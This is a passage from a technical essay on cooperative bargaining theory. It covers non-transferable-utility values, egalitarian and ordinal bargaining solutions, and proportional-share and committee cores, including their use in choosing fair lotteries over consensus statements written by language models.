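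With two people, Harsanyi's solution agrees with Shapley's, so the effort-sharing results are again ½, ½ and ⅔. Like Shapley's, it selects the same outcomes when each person's utility is separately rescaled by an affine transformation, but its selection can change under curved transformations. The two solutions can differ when there are three or more people, because pairs then matter and the solutions can credit the same pair with different amounts.

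### Comparisons as a result of bargaining

The weights look like interpersonal comparisons, and Shapley accepted that description. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), he argues that bargaining makes utility differences comparable, because bargainers must decide how badly they want something as well as what they want. People may compare utilities to be efficient, by maximising a total, or to be equitable, by sharing a gain. An outcome is acceptable as the value of the game only if a single set of weights makes it both efficient and equitable. In a 1988 reprint, he calls interpersonal comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept", meaning that the theory produces comparisons rather than starting from them.

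These comparisons are much weaker than those a utilitarian needs. When person 2's utility is ten times their share, the weights of 10 and 1 mean that person 2 gains ten units of utility for each unit person 1 gives up. The weights depend on the available splits and would change if we measured person 2's utility in different units, so they are not evidence that person 1's satisfaction is worth ten times as much. Kaneko and Wooders find it hard to interpret the weighted game in terms of utility theory at all.

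Shapley also shows that a bargaining theory that meets certain minimal requirements can use cardinal utilities but not purely ordinal ones. In the effort-sharing example, the utilities start as x and 1 − x. Suppose person 1's utility is squared, and each value t of person 2's utility is replaced with 2t − t². Both functions are strictly increasing between 0 and 1 and leave 0 and 1 unchanged. A split x now gives utilities of x² and 1 − x², which still add up to 1, so the set of feasible utilities and the fallbacks are unchanged. A rule that uses only utilities must therefore select the same pair of numbers as before. If that pair is (½, ½), it now corresponds to x ≈ 0.71 instead of x = 0.5. The split stays the same only if x² = x, which means that one person gets everything. The core avoids this problem because it doesn't select a single split.

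Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, shows that one can describe Shapley's solution without mentioning weights. He considers rules that assign a set of payoff lists to each game and proves that only the λ-transfer value satisfies the following axioms:

- *Non-emptiness*: the rule selects at least one list of payoffs in every game that has a λ-transfer value.
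- *Efficiency*: every selected list is Pareto optimal.
- *Conditional additivity*: suppose the rule selects y in one game and z in another. If y + z is Pareto optimal in the sum of the two games, the rule selects y + z there.
- *Unanimity*: if a group can divide one unit of utility when all its members take part, and nobody can achieve anything without them, they divide it equally.
- *Closure invariance*: adding the boundary points of the feasible sets makes no difference.
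- *Scale covariance*: multiplying one person's utility by a positive number multiplies their selected payoffs by the same number.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if the full group loses some options but can still reach a selected list, and smaller groups keep all their options, the rule still selects that list.

Aumann assumes that the boundary of V(N) is smooth, so for each point on it, only one set of weights, up to a common factor, makes the weighted sum of payoffs largest at that point. The slope of the boundary at the selected payoffs therefore determines the weights. He shows that the theorem fails without this smoothness.

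The last axiom is controversial, and Aumann defends it with a story about a committee choosing a speaker. The committee had settled on one of three candidates when he remembered that one of the other two could not have come. He suggested reopening the discussion, and the other members found the idea absurd. One of them, who had recently criticised the axiom after a talk, asked what difference it made, since they had chosen somebody else. Even without the axiom, the λ-transfer value is still the largest rule that satisfies the others, meaning that any other such rule selects only λ-transfer values.

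Unanimity and scale covariance matter more than Aumann's other axioms for how the solution uses utility units. The effort-sharing game, with utilities of x and 1 − x, is a unanimity game for two people, so the unanimity axiom requires an even split of utility. The transformation that turned x into x² left the game's set of possible utility pairs unchanged but moved the even split to a different outcome. A rule that satisfies unanimity therefore cannot be ordinally invariant. Aumann's axioms require cardinal utilities but no prior comparison between people.

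Axioms alone do not settle the choice between Shapley's and Harsanyi's solutions. *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart 1985) derives Harsanyi's solution from axioms formally identical to those Aumann used for Shapley's. But Hart's axioms apply to lists of payoffs for every member of every group, while Aumann's apply only to the final payoffs for everybody.

### The examples of Roth and Shafer

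*Values for Games without Sidepayments* (Roth 1980) presents games in which these solutions seem inconsistent with rational play. In the best-known one, persons 1 and 2 can work together and get 50 each. Either of them can instead work with person 3, and then gets p while person 3 gets 100 − p, where p is between 0 and 50. Whoever is left out gets nothing. All three together can choose any of these partnerships or draw lots among them.

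Persons 1 and 2 both do best by working together, and they don't need anybody's permission. Roth concludes that rational players would choose this outcome. It is also the only outcome in the core, since persons 1 and 2 would block any other partnership or lottery. But the λ-transfer value gives each person an expected payoff of 33⅓, whatever p is. With equal weights, each pair's payoffs add up to 100, so all three people look equally useful. The calculation treats persons 1 and 3 as if they could divide their 100 in any way, although person 1 can never get more than p from that partnership.

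Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, replied that person 1 cannot be sure of ending up with person 2. If person 1 refuses an offer to work with person 3, and person 2 then accepts the same offer, person 1 gets nothing. With p = 45, person 1 should refuse only if they are more than 90% confident that person 2 will refuse too. Accepting could therefore be sensible, which would give person 3 bargaining power.

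The reply is much less convincing for small p. With p = 5, person 1 needs to be only just over 10% confident to refuse, yet the λ-transfer value still gives person 3 a third of the total. Persons 1 and 2 could also remove the risk by talking to each other first. Roth and Aumann continued the argument in 1986, with a reply from Roth and a rejoinder from Aumann.

Wayne Shafer found similar problems in trade, also in 1980. In a simplified version of one of his examples, person 1 owns a litre of one ingredient, person 2 owns a litre of another, and person 3 owns nothing. Persons 1 and 2 can only use the ingredients in equal amounts, so their utility is the smaller of the two amounts they have. Person 3's utility is the average of the two amounts. With equal weights, the totals are:

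- 0 for each person alone
- 1 for persons 1 and 2
- ½ for person 3 with either of the others, who hands over their litre
- 1 for all three.

The Shapley value is 5/12 each for persons 1 and 2 and 1/6 for person 3, and dividing both ingredients in these proportions achieves it. Person 3 receives a sixth of everything, although the other two could keep it all, because the calculation again allows imaginary transfers of utility. Person 1 has no reason to give person 3 a litre for nothing, but the calculation assumes that person 3 could pass back some of the resulting utility.

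Shafer also noticed that the procedure can treat two identical people differently if it gives one of them a weight of zero. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, found an example of unequal treatment with only positive weights, so excluding zero weights, as Aumann does, is not enough to prevent it.

Harsanyi's solution does better in these examples. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated it for the games of Roth and Shafer and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". In the trading example it gives ½ each to persons 1 and 2 and nothing to person 3. Persons 1 and 3 cannot give person 1 any utility, so their equal dividend is zero. In Roth's game the solution is (50 − p/3, 50 − p/3, 2p/3). Person 3 gets 30 when p is 45 but only 2 when p is 3, which fits Aumann's point about bargaining power better than Shapley's solution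 does. But "disappear" is too strong for Roth's game, because persons 1 and 2 still get less than the 50 each that they could secure as a pair, so they would block this outcome too.

*Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* (Harsanyi 1980) argues that cooperative solutions in general often run into such difficulties, and that it is better to model the bargaining as a non-cooperative game, which specifies the moves open to each person.

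### Egalitarian solutions

In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) take the comparison between people as an input. Their *egalitarian solutions* require the members of a group to gain equally from cooperating, as measured on a common scale. The construction uses the same equal dividends as Harsanyi's, but the weights are fixed in advance and the result doesn't have to maximise the weighted sum of utilities.

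In the effort-sharing example, if we treat the two utility scales as comparable, the people gain equally when x = 1 − x, so x = ½. If we multiply person 2's utility by ten, the condition becomes x = 10(1 − x), and person 1 gets 10/11 of the effort. No weight adjusts to cancel the change. On the egalitarian view, the division should change because the new numbers mean that person 2 gains ten times as much from the same effort and needs less of it to be equally well off.

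Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, suggests calling these "comparable utilities" solutions, because they select the same outcomes after a rescaling only if everyone's utility is rescaled in the same way. The same difference appears in the axioms. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, obtains the egalitarian solution by taking Hart's axioms for Harsanyi's solution, dropping scale covariance and adjusting the class of games.

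A fixed scale makes it possible to guarantee that nobody in a group loses when the group gains new options and nothing else changes. Suppose two people can choose between plans with utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75). They can also draw lots between plans, and both get 0 if they disagree. The λ-transfer value and the egalitarian solution both select (75, 75). If a plan worth (100, 70) is then added, the λ-transfer value selects it, with weights of 7 and 10, so person 2 loses 5. The egalitarian solution selects a lottery between (100, 70) and (0, 100) that gives both people about 77.

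### Which transformations each solution survives

The table gives the weakest assumption about utilities under which each solution works. It also shows how much effort person 1 gets in the example under three versions of person 2's utility. Person 1's utility is always x. As before, φᵢ is any strictly increasing function, and a and aᵢ are positive numbers. The last row assumes that an analyst recalculates each group's total from the new numbers.

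| Solution | Transformations it survives | 1 − x | 10(1 − x) | √(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core without transferable utility | φᵢ(uᵢ), a separate function for each person | any x | any x | any x |
| λ-transfer value and Harsanyi's solution | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, separate constants for each person | ½ | ½ | ⅔ |
| Egalitarian solution | auᵢ + bᵢ, the same a for everybody | ½ | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Largest sum of utilities | auᵢ + bᵢ, the same a for everybody | any x | 0 | ¾ |
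| Core, Shapley value and nucleolus with transferable utility | auᵢ + bᵢ, the same a for everybody | – | – | – |

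## Lotteries and proportional shares: the cores proposed for AI systems

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. Anyone who sets up a model to answer for several people is therefore choosing a lottery over possible answers. Those people have to compare lotteries, and ordinal utilities don't contain enough information for that.

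In the earlier coin-flip example, squaring a person's utilities made them prefer a coin flip for all of an AI's effort to half of it for certain. If two people with these utilities share the AI, they block the coin flip under their original utilities, because both prefer an even split. After squaring, both prefer the coin flip, so they block the even split instead.

The earlier invariance proof applied an increasing function to the utilities that each group can secure. With lotteries these are expected utilities, and only an affine function gives the same result whether we apply it before or after averaging. A core over lotteries therefore stays the same if we rescale each person's utilities by a separate increasing affine function, but a curved transformation can change it. This core requires cardinal utilities, but we still don't have to compare them between people.

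### A proportional share of the probability

The ordinary core also requires a list of what each group can do alone. When a system publishes one text for everybody, a group may have no alternative of its own, so someone has to decide what it is entitled to. One answer is a share of the probability in proportion to the group's size. Let uᵢ(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p. A group S out of n people blocks p if there is a lottery p′ with

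(|S|/n) · uᵢ(p′) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every i in S,

and the inequality is strict for at least one member. The lotteries that no group blocks form the *proportional-share core*, also called the ex-ante core. Three people out of ten, for instance, can use 30% of the probability as they like. The condition counts the other 70% as worth zero to them.

Multiplying person i's utilities by a positive number multiplies both sides, so nothing changes. Adding a constant b does make a difference, because the condition for person i then becomes

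(|S|/n) · uᵢ(p′) ≥ uᵢ(p) + (1 − |S|/n) · b.

A positive b makes it harder for person i to join any blocking group that doesn't include everyone. Suppose there are two people and two outcomes, X and Y. Person 2's utilities are 0 for X and 1 for Y, and the table shows what happens when we shift person 1's utilities.

| Person 1's utilities for X and Y | Person 1 blocks if X's probability is | Person 2 blocks if X's probability is | Probability of X in the core |
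|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | below ½ | above ½ | exactly ½ |
| 2 and 1 | (never blocks) | above ½ | anything from 0 to ½ |
| 0 and −1 | below 1 | above ½ | none, the core is empty |

Person 1's preferences over lotteries are the same in every row. In the second row, half of person 1's best utility is 1, and Y provides that, so the core includes choosing Y with certainty. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* that the core guarantees each person 1/n of their highest utility, which is a weak guarantee if their worst outcome is worth much more than zero.

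### Naming a fallback

We can remove the dependence on the zero point by saying what happens with the rest of the probability. Let d be the fallback outcome. The condition becomes

(|S|/n) · uᵢ(p′) + (1 − |S|/n) · uᵢ(d) ≥ uᵢ(p).

The weights on the left add up to 1, so adding a constant to a person's utilities raises both sides equally and cancels. Mixing in d has the same effect as shifting everybody's utilities so that d is worth zero. Each person now compares two lotteries, p and a mixture of p′ with d, which requires no utility numbers.

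The choice of fallback matters a lot. Cookson and colleagues study decisions that harm people, such as which neighbourhoods lose power during a shortage. The original condition makes no sense for these decisions. If p gives one of ten people a utility of −10, a tenth of that is only −1, so this person could block p by proposing p itself. Cookson and colleagues instead define a *completion core*, in which each member of a blocking group assumes that the remaining probability goes to their own worst outcome. Utilities measured from each person's worst outcome are never negative, which guarantees that the completion core is non-empty.

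With ten people, each is guaranteed only a tenth of the distance from their worst outcome to their best. The guarantee also depends on which outcomes are on the list, including ones nobody would choose. Suppose we add a disastrous outcome Z to the first row of the table, worth −1 to person 1 and 0 to person 2. Person 1 can now claim only half of 1 plus half of −1, which is zero, so the core again includes every lottery between X and Y that gives X at most ½.

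A more generous fallback can leave the core empty. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, measures each person's gains relative to their expected utility under random assignment, and shows that the product of these gains has the same maximisers even if each person's utilities are separately rescaled by an affine transformation. If we used the even lottery between X and Y as the fallback for a proportional-share core, person 1 could claim X with probability ¾, ½ from their own share and ¼ from the fallback. Person 2 could likewise claim Y with probability ¾, and no lottery satisfies both claims. Naming a fallback therefore restores affine invariance, but it guarantees a non-empty core only if the fallback is bad enough.

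### A lottery over consensus statements

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the proportional-share core to text, using the definition from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of step-by-step choices.) The task is to produce a statement on behalf of several people who have written their opinions on an issue. The Habermas Machine, an earlier system for this task, drafts complete statements and then applies a voting procedure. Blair and Larson object that the language model still controls which statements reach the vote, and they build fairness into the writing process instead.

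A separate language model represents each person, either one trained on that person's preferences or a general model prompted with their opinion. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a statement X gives Pᵢ(X), the probability that person i's model would write exactly X. Blair and Larson use this probability as person i's utility.

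A further model proposes a limited number of next tokens at each step, which produces a tree of possible statements. The method then works as follows:

1. Calculate every person's likelihood for every complete statement in the tree.
2. Find the lottery p* over statements that maximises the *Nash welfare*, the product of everybody's expected utilities. It is easier to maximise the sum of their logarithms, Σ log uᵢ(p), which is a convex optimisation problem.
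3. Turn p* into instructions for writing one token at a time. If p* gives three statements probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two begin with "We", the system writes "We" with probability 0.8. It then continues with the first statement in 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of those cases.

Following these instructions reproduces p* exactly. The remaining question is why p* is in the core. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, give a short proof for a related core that also works here. Suppose we shift a little probability from p* towards any other lottery p′. Since p* is the maximum, the sum of logarithms cannot start to rise, and taking the derivative gives

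Σ uᵢ(p′)/uᵢ(p*) ≤ n, summed over all n people.

If a group S could block p* with p′, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger. The members' ratios would then add up to more than n. Nobody else's ratio is negative, so the sum over everyone would also be more than n, which is impossible. The last step fails if utilities can be negative.

The rule is Nash's bargaining solution with a fallback likelihood of zero, equivalent to a text that the person's model would never write. Multiplying one person's likelihoods by ten doesn't change p*, so Blair and Larson don't have to compare utilities between people.

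They tested the result on a small artificial tree with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which gives 81 possible statements. The simulated people were random vectors rather than language models. Each person favoured tokens whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to their own, and a polarisation parameter controlled how strong this preference was. For each policy and each group, a linear program found the largest factor by which the group could multiply all its members' utilities using its share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the group blocks the policy.

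With no polarisation, every statement has a likelihood of 1/81 for everyone, so no group can block anything. As polarisation rose, the three policies diverged:

- The Nash-welfare policy stayed at a factor of 1 throughout.
- A uniform policy, which makes all 81 statements equally likely, became steadily easier to block.
- A utilitarian policy, which always writes the statement with the largest total likelihood, became highly blockable.

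The proof guarantees the first result. The utilitarian result shows how much maximizing a sum of utilities can neglect some people. If the winning statement has almost no likelihood for one person, even a 1/n chance of their favourite is many times better for them. But the test is much simpler than real writing, because the earlier text cancels out of the formula for the next token, so a simulated person's preferences among tokens never depend on it.

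The size of the tree is the main practical obstacle. With ten candidate tokens per step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible statements of 50 tokens, and the method has to list them all. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time, which leaves fewer statements. The resulting lottery is in the core relative to the statements that remain, but it may be much worse than a lottery over all of them. Suppose two people both have a likelihood of 0.9 for one statement and 0.01 for another. If only the second remains, choosing it is the only outcome in the core, although both people greatly prefer the first. Blair and Larson prove that there is no general limit on how much Nash welfare can be lost this way.

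### Likelihood and log-likelihood

Blair and Larson use likelihoods for lotteries and log-likelihoods for choosing a single statement. Log-likelihoods can be added up token by token, and they match the rewards implicit in some methods of training models on preferences. Blair and Larson then apply maximin, looking for the statement whose lowest log-likelihood across people is highest.

The logarithm is increasing but curved, so it keeps each person's ranking of statements but changes their ranking of lotteries. The change can be large. Suppose A is person 1's favourite statement, B is person 2's, and C is a compromise. The last two columns give base-10 log-likelihoods, with each person's worst statement set to 0.

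| | Likelihood, person 1 | Likelihood, person 2 | Log scale, person 1 | Log scale, person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 1 | 1 |

With likelihoods as utilities, both people prefer the coin flip to the compromise, C. Either could block C alone, since a half chance of 0.1 is worth 0.05. The Nash-welfare lottery is the coin flip, so the system would publish one side's statement or the other's and never the compromise. On the log scale, both people prefer C to the coin flip, and C is in the core. There seems to be little reason for a method for finding consensus to assume, without evidence, the attitude to risk that likelihoods imply.

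We also cannot put raw log-likelihoods into the proportional-share condition, because they are negative for any statement that a model is not certain to write, and so fail in the same way as costs. Measuring from the worst statement, as in the table, solves this but makes the result sensitive to very unlikely texts. If the tree also contained gibberish with a likelihood of one in a billion for both people, A would be worth 8 to person 1 and 6 to person 2. Half of each person's best utility would be 4, and A, B and C would all exceed that for both people, so neither person could block any of them alone. If we used likelihoods instead of log-likelihoods, the gibberish would make almost no difference.

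For single statements, maximin selects C whether it uses likelihoods or log-likelihoods, because the same logarithm applies to everyone and the person with the lowest likelihood also has the lowest log-likelihood. But maximin treats a likelihood of 0.02 from one person's model as equal to 0.02 from another's, and multiplying one person's likelihoods by ten could change the choice. Blair and Larson's single-statement method therefore depends on interpersonal comparisons, which their lottery avoids.

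Blair and Larson's evidence from real people cannot show which scale is right. They used data from 42 participants who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. A model prompted with a participant's opinion scored the same statements by average log-likelihood per token. The scores correlated with the ratings, more strongly when the model was given more of the opinion, but the correlation was still somewhat low with the full text. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rankings and would be the same for any monotone transformation of the scores. Learning about people's attitudes to lotteries would require asking them about lotteries. Averaging per token can also change the ranking of statements of different lengths, so the scores in this test are not quite the utilities in either method.

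The single-statement experiments also average per token. They measure perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability per token, and they report it for the person whose model gives the statement the highest perplexity. Over three scenarios, a search through the token tree averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary samples and 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine. In a later comparison on other scenarios, the best of 50 ordinary samples did slightly better than the search (7.43 against 7.84), and clearly better when a different model calculated the perplexity (7.58 against 10.16). The advantage of searching token by token therefore depends on how many ordinary samples it is compared with.

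### Counting only favourites

Caiata and colleagues avoid the question of utility scales by measuring each person's share of the decision instead of their expected utility. They study *multi-agent bandits*, in which a system repeatedly chooses one of several options and everybody receives some reward from it. The system starts without information about the average rewards. A policy gives each option a probability. A person's *decision share* is the probability of their favourite option, or the total probability of their favourites if several tie. The *procedural core* uses the same blocking condition as the proportional-share core, with decision shares in place of expected utilities.

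In their example, option 1 is worth 1 to person 1 and nothing to person 2, while option 2 is worth 0.99 to person 1 and 1 to person 2. Maximising Nash welfare always selects option 2. Person 1's decision share is then zero, so person 1 blocks this policy by putting their half of the probability on option 1. The procedural core contains only the even lottery. Moving from option 2 to that lottery raises person 1's expected utility by 0.005 and lowers person 2's by 0.5.

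Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they think having a say is valuable in itself. They cite a woman who left traffic court angry, although the judge had dismissed her case, because he had never heard her argument. They also prove that every policy in the procedural core is *procedurally fair*, meaning that its probability can be divided into n equal parts, one per person, with each part assigned to that person's favourites. If two of three people favour option 1 and the third favours option 2, this requires probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓.

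The procedural core is ordinally invariant even though it deals with lotteries, because a monotone transformation never changes which option is someone's favourite and a decision share has a natural zero. But it ignores everything below the top of each ranking. Suppose A is worth 1 to person 1 and 0 to person 2, B is the reverse, and a compromise C is worth 0.99 to both. C is nobody's favourite, so the procedural core again requires a coin flip between A and B, which gives each person an expected 0.5 instead of 0.99. Under any of the earlier definitions, the two would block this outcome together because they both prefer C.

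Caiata and colleagues reply that the inefficiency is not a defect when representation is itself a goal. This reply is more convincing in the first example, where the two people disagree about the change, than in this one. On 7,776 synthetic problems, they found that procedurally fair policies lost little total utility or equality, so conflicts this severe may be uncommon, at least with preferences like those they generated.

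### Counting seats

Fain and colleagues distinguish giving a group a share of utility from giving it a share of resources. The best-studied core of the second kind concerns elections. Suppose n voters elect a committee of k candidates. Each voter approves some of the candidates and prefers committees that contain more of them. A group S can afford a set of candidates T if

|T| ≤ k · |S|/n,

and it blocks a committee W if it can afford some T that contains more approved candidates than W for every member of S. The *committee core* consists of the committees that no group blocks.

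*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six voters and three seats, so two voters are entitled to one seat.

| Voters | Approve | Approved in {c₁, c₃, c₅} | Approved in {c₂, c₅} | Approved in {c₂, c₄, c₅} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁, c₂, c₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | c₂, c₄ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | c₂, c₅ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | c₄, c₅ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

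Voters 2 to 5 are entitled to two seats and all prefer {c₂, c₅} to the committee {c₁, c₃, c₅}, so they block it. The committee {c₂, c₄, c₅} is in the core because only voter 1 could do better, and that would take two seats, which is more than one voter is entitled to.

Each voter compares their own count under T with their own count under W, without multiplying either by a fraction. If we squared one voter's counts and took the logarithm of another's (after adding 1), the same groups would block the same committees. The committee core is therefore ordinally invariant and doesn't depend on a zero point. It does make an assumption about the fallback, since a blocking group ignores whoever fills the remaining seats, but that assumption doesn't involve the scale of anyone's utility.

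For years nobody knew whether the committee core could be empty, and researchers settled for approximate versions. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it never is, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. They also give an algorithm that finds a committee in the core in polynomial time. Their proof finds a committee W for which voters can make imaginary payments that meet these conditions:

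- Each voter has a budget of 1, pays only for approved winners and keeps the rest in reserve.
- A voter's reserve is at least as large as any of their payments.
- No winner receives more than n/k in total.
- The supporters of any losing candidate hold less than n/k in reserve between them.

Such payments rule out blocking. Suppose every member of S prefers T to W. For each candidate in T that a member approves, charge the member their payment if the candidate is in W and their reserve if not. Each member approves more candidates in T than in W, so every approved winner missing from T can be matched with a new approved candidate for whom the member is charged at least as much. At least one new approved candidate is left over, and the member is charged their reserve for that one. Every member therefore pays at least their full budget of 1, and the group pays at least |S|. But no candidate in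 T collects more than n/k, and the new ones collect less, so the total is below |T| · n/k. Therefore |S| < |T| · n/k, and the group cannot afford T.

Berker and colleagues mention uses of the core in AI, such as training one model on data from many contributors, where a group that could do better by training its own model may leave. Assigning seats works well when there are several things to divide. If k = 1, as when a system must publish one statement, a group is entitled to the seat only if it includes all n voters. The committee core then excludes a statement only if everybody prefers another one, and a minority is entitled to nothing. The proportional-share core can give that minority something because a lottery can divide the probability of being published among several statements.

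## How much the core leaves undecided

When two people can each refuse a deal, the core contains every outcome that gives both at least their fallback and that they could not both improve on. In the effort-sharing example, every split that uses all of the AI's effort is in the core, so the core rules out waste but leaves the division open. Larger groups often face the same problem. Serrano remarks that the core is usually a large set and contains outcomes that treat people very differently.

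Nash's solution picks one split from this range, but it needs cardinal utilities. With ordinal utilities and two people, no rule based on utilities alone can pick a compromise.

### Why two rankings cannot select a compromise

Shapley's argument in *Utility comparison and the theory of games* explains why. In the effort-sharing example, replacing person 1's utility a with a² and person 2's utility b with 1 − (1 − b)² maps the frontier a + b = 1 onto itself and keeps the fallback at (0, 0). An ordinally invariant rule must therefore select a pair that this relabelling doesn't change. Each function leaves only 0 and 1 unchanged, so each person's utility in that pair must be 0 or 1.

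That leaves four candidates: (0, 0), where the two people never agree; (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one person gets everything; and (1, 1), which is impossible. Safra and Samet describe the same four solutions for two-person problems in general in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*. The argument generalises because every two-person problem has a relabelling that maps its efficient set onto itself while moving points along it, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

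The argument extends to any two compromises, such as those giving person 1 50% and 90% of the effort. Some increasing function f leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and moves 0.5 to 0.9. If we apply f to person 1's utility and replace b with 1 − f(1 − b) for person 2, the frontier again maps onto itself, and the even split moves to the 90% split. Rankings therefore give no basis for distinguishing one compromise from another. An ordinally invariant rule that selects a set of outcomes must include either every compromise or none of them, so the two-person core can't be made smaller if we want to allow compromises and use only this information. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives the example of two people who both prefer more cake to less, and so have identical ordinal preferences however hungry each of them is.

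The proof has two assumptions that one could drop. One is that the options form a continuous range. Kıbrıs notes that many ordinally invariant rules exist when the number of options is finite. An increasing function that maps a finite list of numbers onto itself must leave each number where it is, so the relabelling no longer moves anything. If the AI can give person 1 only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its effort, "take the middle option" is a good ordinal rule. But its result depends on which options are on the list, and adding 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% would change the middle option from 50% to 80%.

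The proof also assumes that the rule uses only utilities. A rule that divides the AI's working hours equally ignores utility numbers, so relabelling them doesn't change its result. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* also uses other information, in a more elaborate way, building a two-person solution from the logical relations between the items under negotiation. Such rules need something physical to work with, and two people who disagree about the wording of a single public statement have no obvious quantity to divide.

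A third option is to require less invariance. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, requires a rule to be invariant only under enough ordinal transformations to move any fallback to zero. He adds three conditions: the two people cannot both do better than the selected outcome, both gain from the agreement, and the rule treats sequences of bargaining problems consistently. Any rule that satisfies all four conditions must equalise the two people's gains on some pair of utility scales. Someone has to choose those scales, and doing so means comparing the two people's utilities.

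### Three people can compromise

Oddly, the impossibility disappears when a third person joins. Suppose three people share the AI's effort, with utilities equal to their shares, so that the frontier is a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1. We look for relabellings f₁, f₂ and f₃ that leave 0 and 1 alone and map this frontier onto itself. They must satisfy

f₁(a) + f₂(b) = 1 − f₃(1 − a − b).

The right-hand side depends only on the sum a + b. Setting b = 0 shows that it equals f₁(a + b), and setting a = 0 then shows that f₂ is the same function as f₁. So f₁(a) + f₁(b) = f₁(a + b), and the only increasing function with this property that takes 1 to 1 is f₁(a) = a. By the same reasoning, f₃(a) = a. The trick that moved the two-person frontier along itself therefore fails with three people. Their frontier shows how the trade-off between any two of them changes as the third gets more, and relabelling each person's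 utility separately cannot hide this.

Shapley and Martin Shubik found a rule that exploits the extra information. Start from the fallback p⁰. At each step k, find the point pᵏ for which these three points are all on the frontier:

- (pᵏ⁻¹₁, pᵏ₂, pᵏ₃)
- (pᵏ₁, pᵏ⁻¹₂, pᵏ₃)
- (pᵏ₁, pᵏ₂, pᵏ⁻¹₃)

If any one person went back to their previous utility while the others took their new ones, the result would be only just feasible. The *Shapley–Shubik rule* selects the limit of these points.

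In our example, everybody has the same utility at each step, so the conditions reduce to pᵏ⁻¹ + 2pᵏ = 1. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, works through this case and notes that from the third step on, each value is the average of the previous two.

| Step | Utility of each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 9/8 |
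| 4 | 5/16 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 11/32 | 33/32 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1 |

The points fall alternately beyond and below the frontier, and their distance from ⅓ halves each time. If we square person 1's utility, the first step gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/2) and the limit is (1/9, 1/3, 1/3), which is still a third of the effort for everyone. This is because each step depends only on whether certain points are on the frontier, and relabelling utilities doesn't change that. For the same reason, the rule divides any single divisible good equally among three people who each want more of it.

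The same construction fails for two people. From (0, 0), the first step goes to (1, 1), because each person can have 1 when the other has 0. The second step returns to (0, 0), and the sequence alternates between those two points forever.

Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, shows that the rule can also come out of a negotiation, although its definition as the limit of partly infeasible points looks artificial. Persons 1 and 2 first look for a provisional deal. Person 3 then makes a counter-offer to one of them, and the person left out can respond. Some moves reopen the talks and use up a round, and if the rounds run out, everybody gets their fallback. In our example, with one round there is an equilibrium in which persons 1, 2 and 3 get shares of ½, 0 and ½. With two rounds the shares are ¼, ½ and ¼, and with three they are ⅜, ¼ and ⅜. They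 approach a third each as the number of rounds grows. The game uses no lotteries, so ordinal preferences are enough for the players too. To show that the equilibrium is unique, Vidal-Puga has to add assumptions about what people do when they are indifferent, including that person 3 sometimes picks the option that hurts person 1 most.

### More people, and too many rules

With four or more people, several points can satisfy the conditions for the next step. Safra and Samet prove that at least one always does. If the current point is below the frontier, they give each person the lowest utility that person gets among these points. If it is above the frontier, they give each person the highest. Finding a person's lowest or highest utility requires only the order of that person's utilities, so the result remains ordinally invariant. Repeating the step leads to an efficient outcome that treats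 people symmetrically.

Such rules do exist for larger groups, but there are infinitely many of them. Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, construct a continuum of ordinal, symmetric and efficient rules. For three people, Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, finds infinitely many ordinally invariant rules. Someone who rejects the core because it leaves too many outcomes open still has to choose among these rules.

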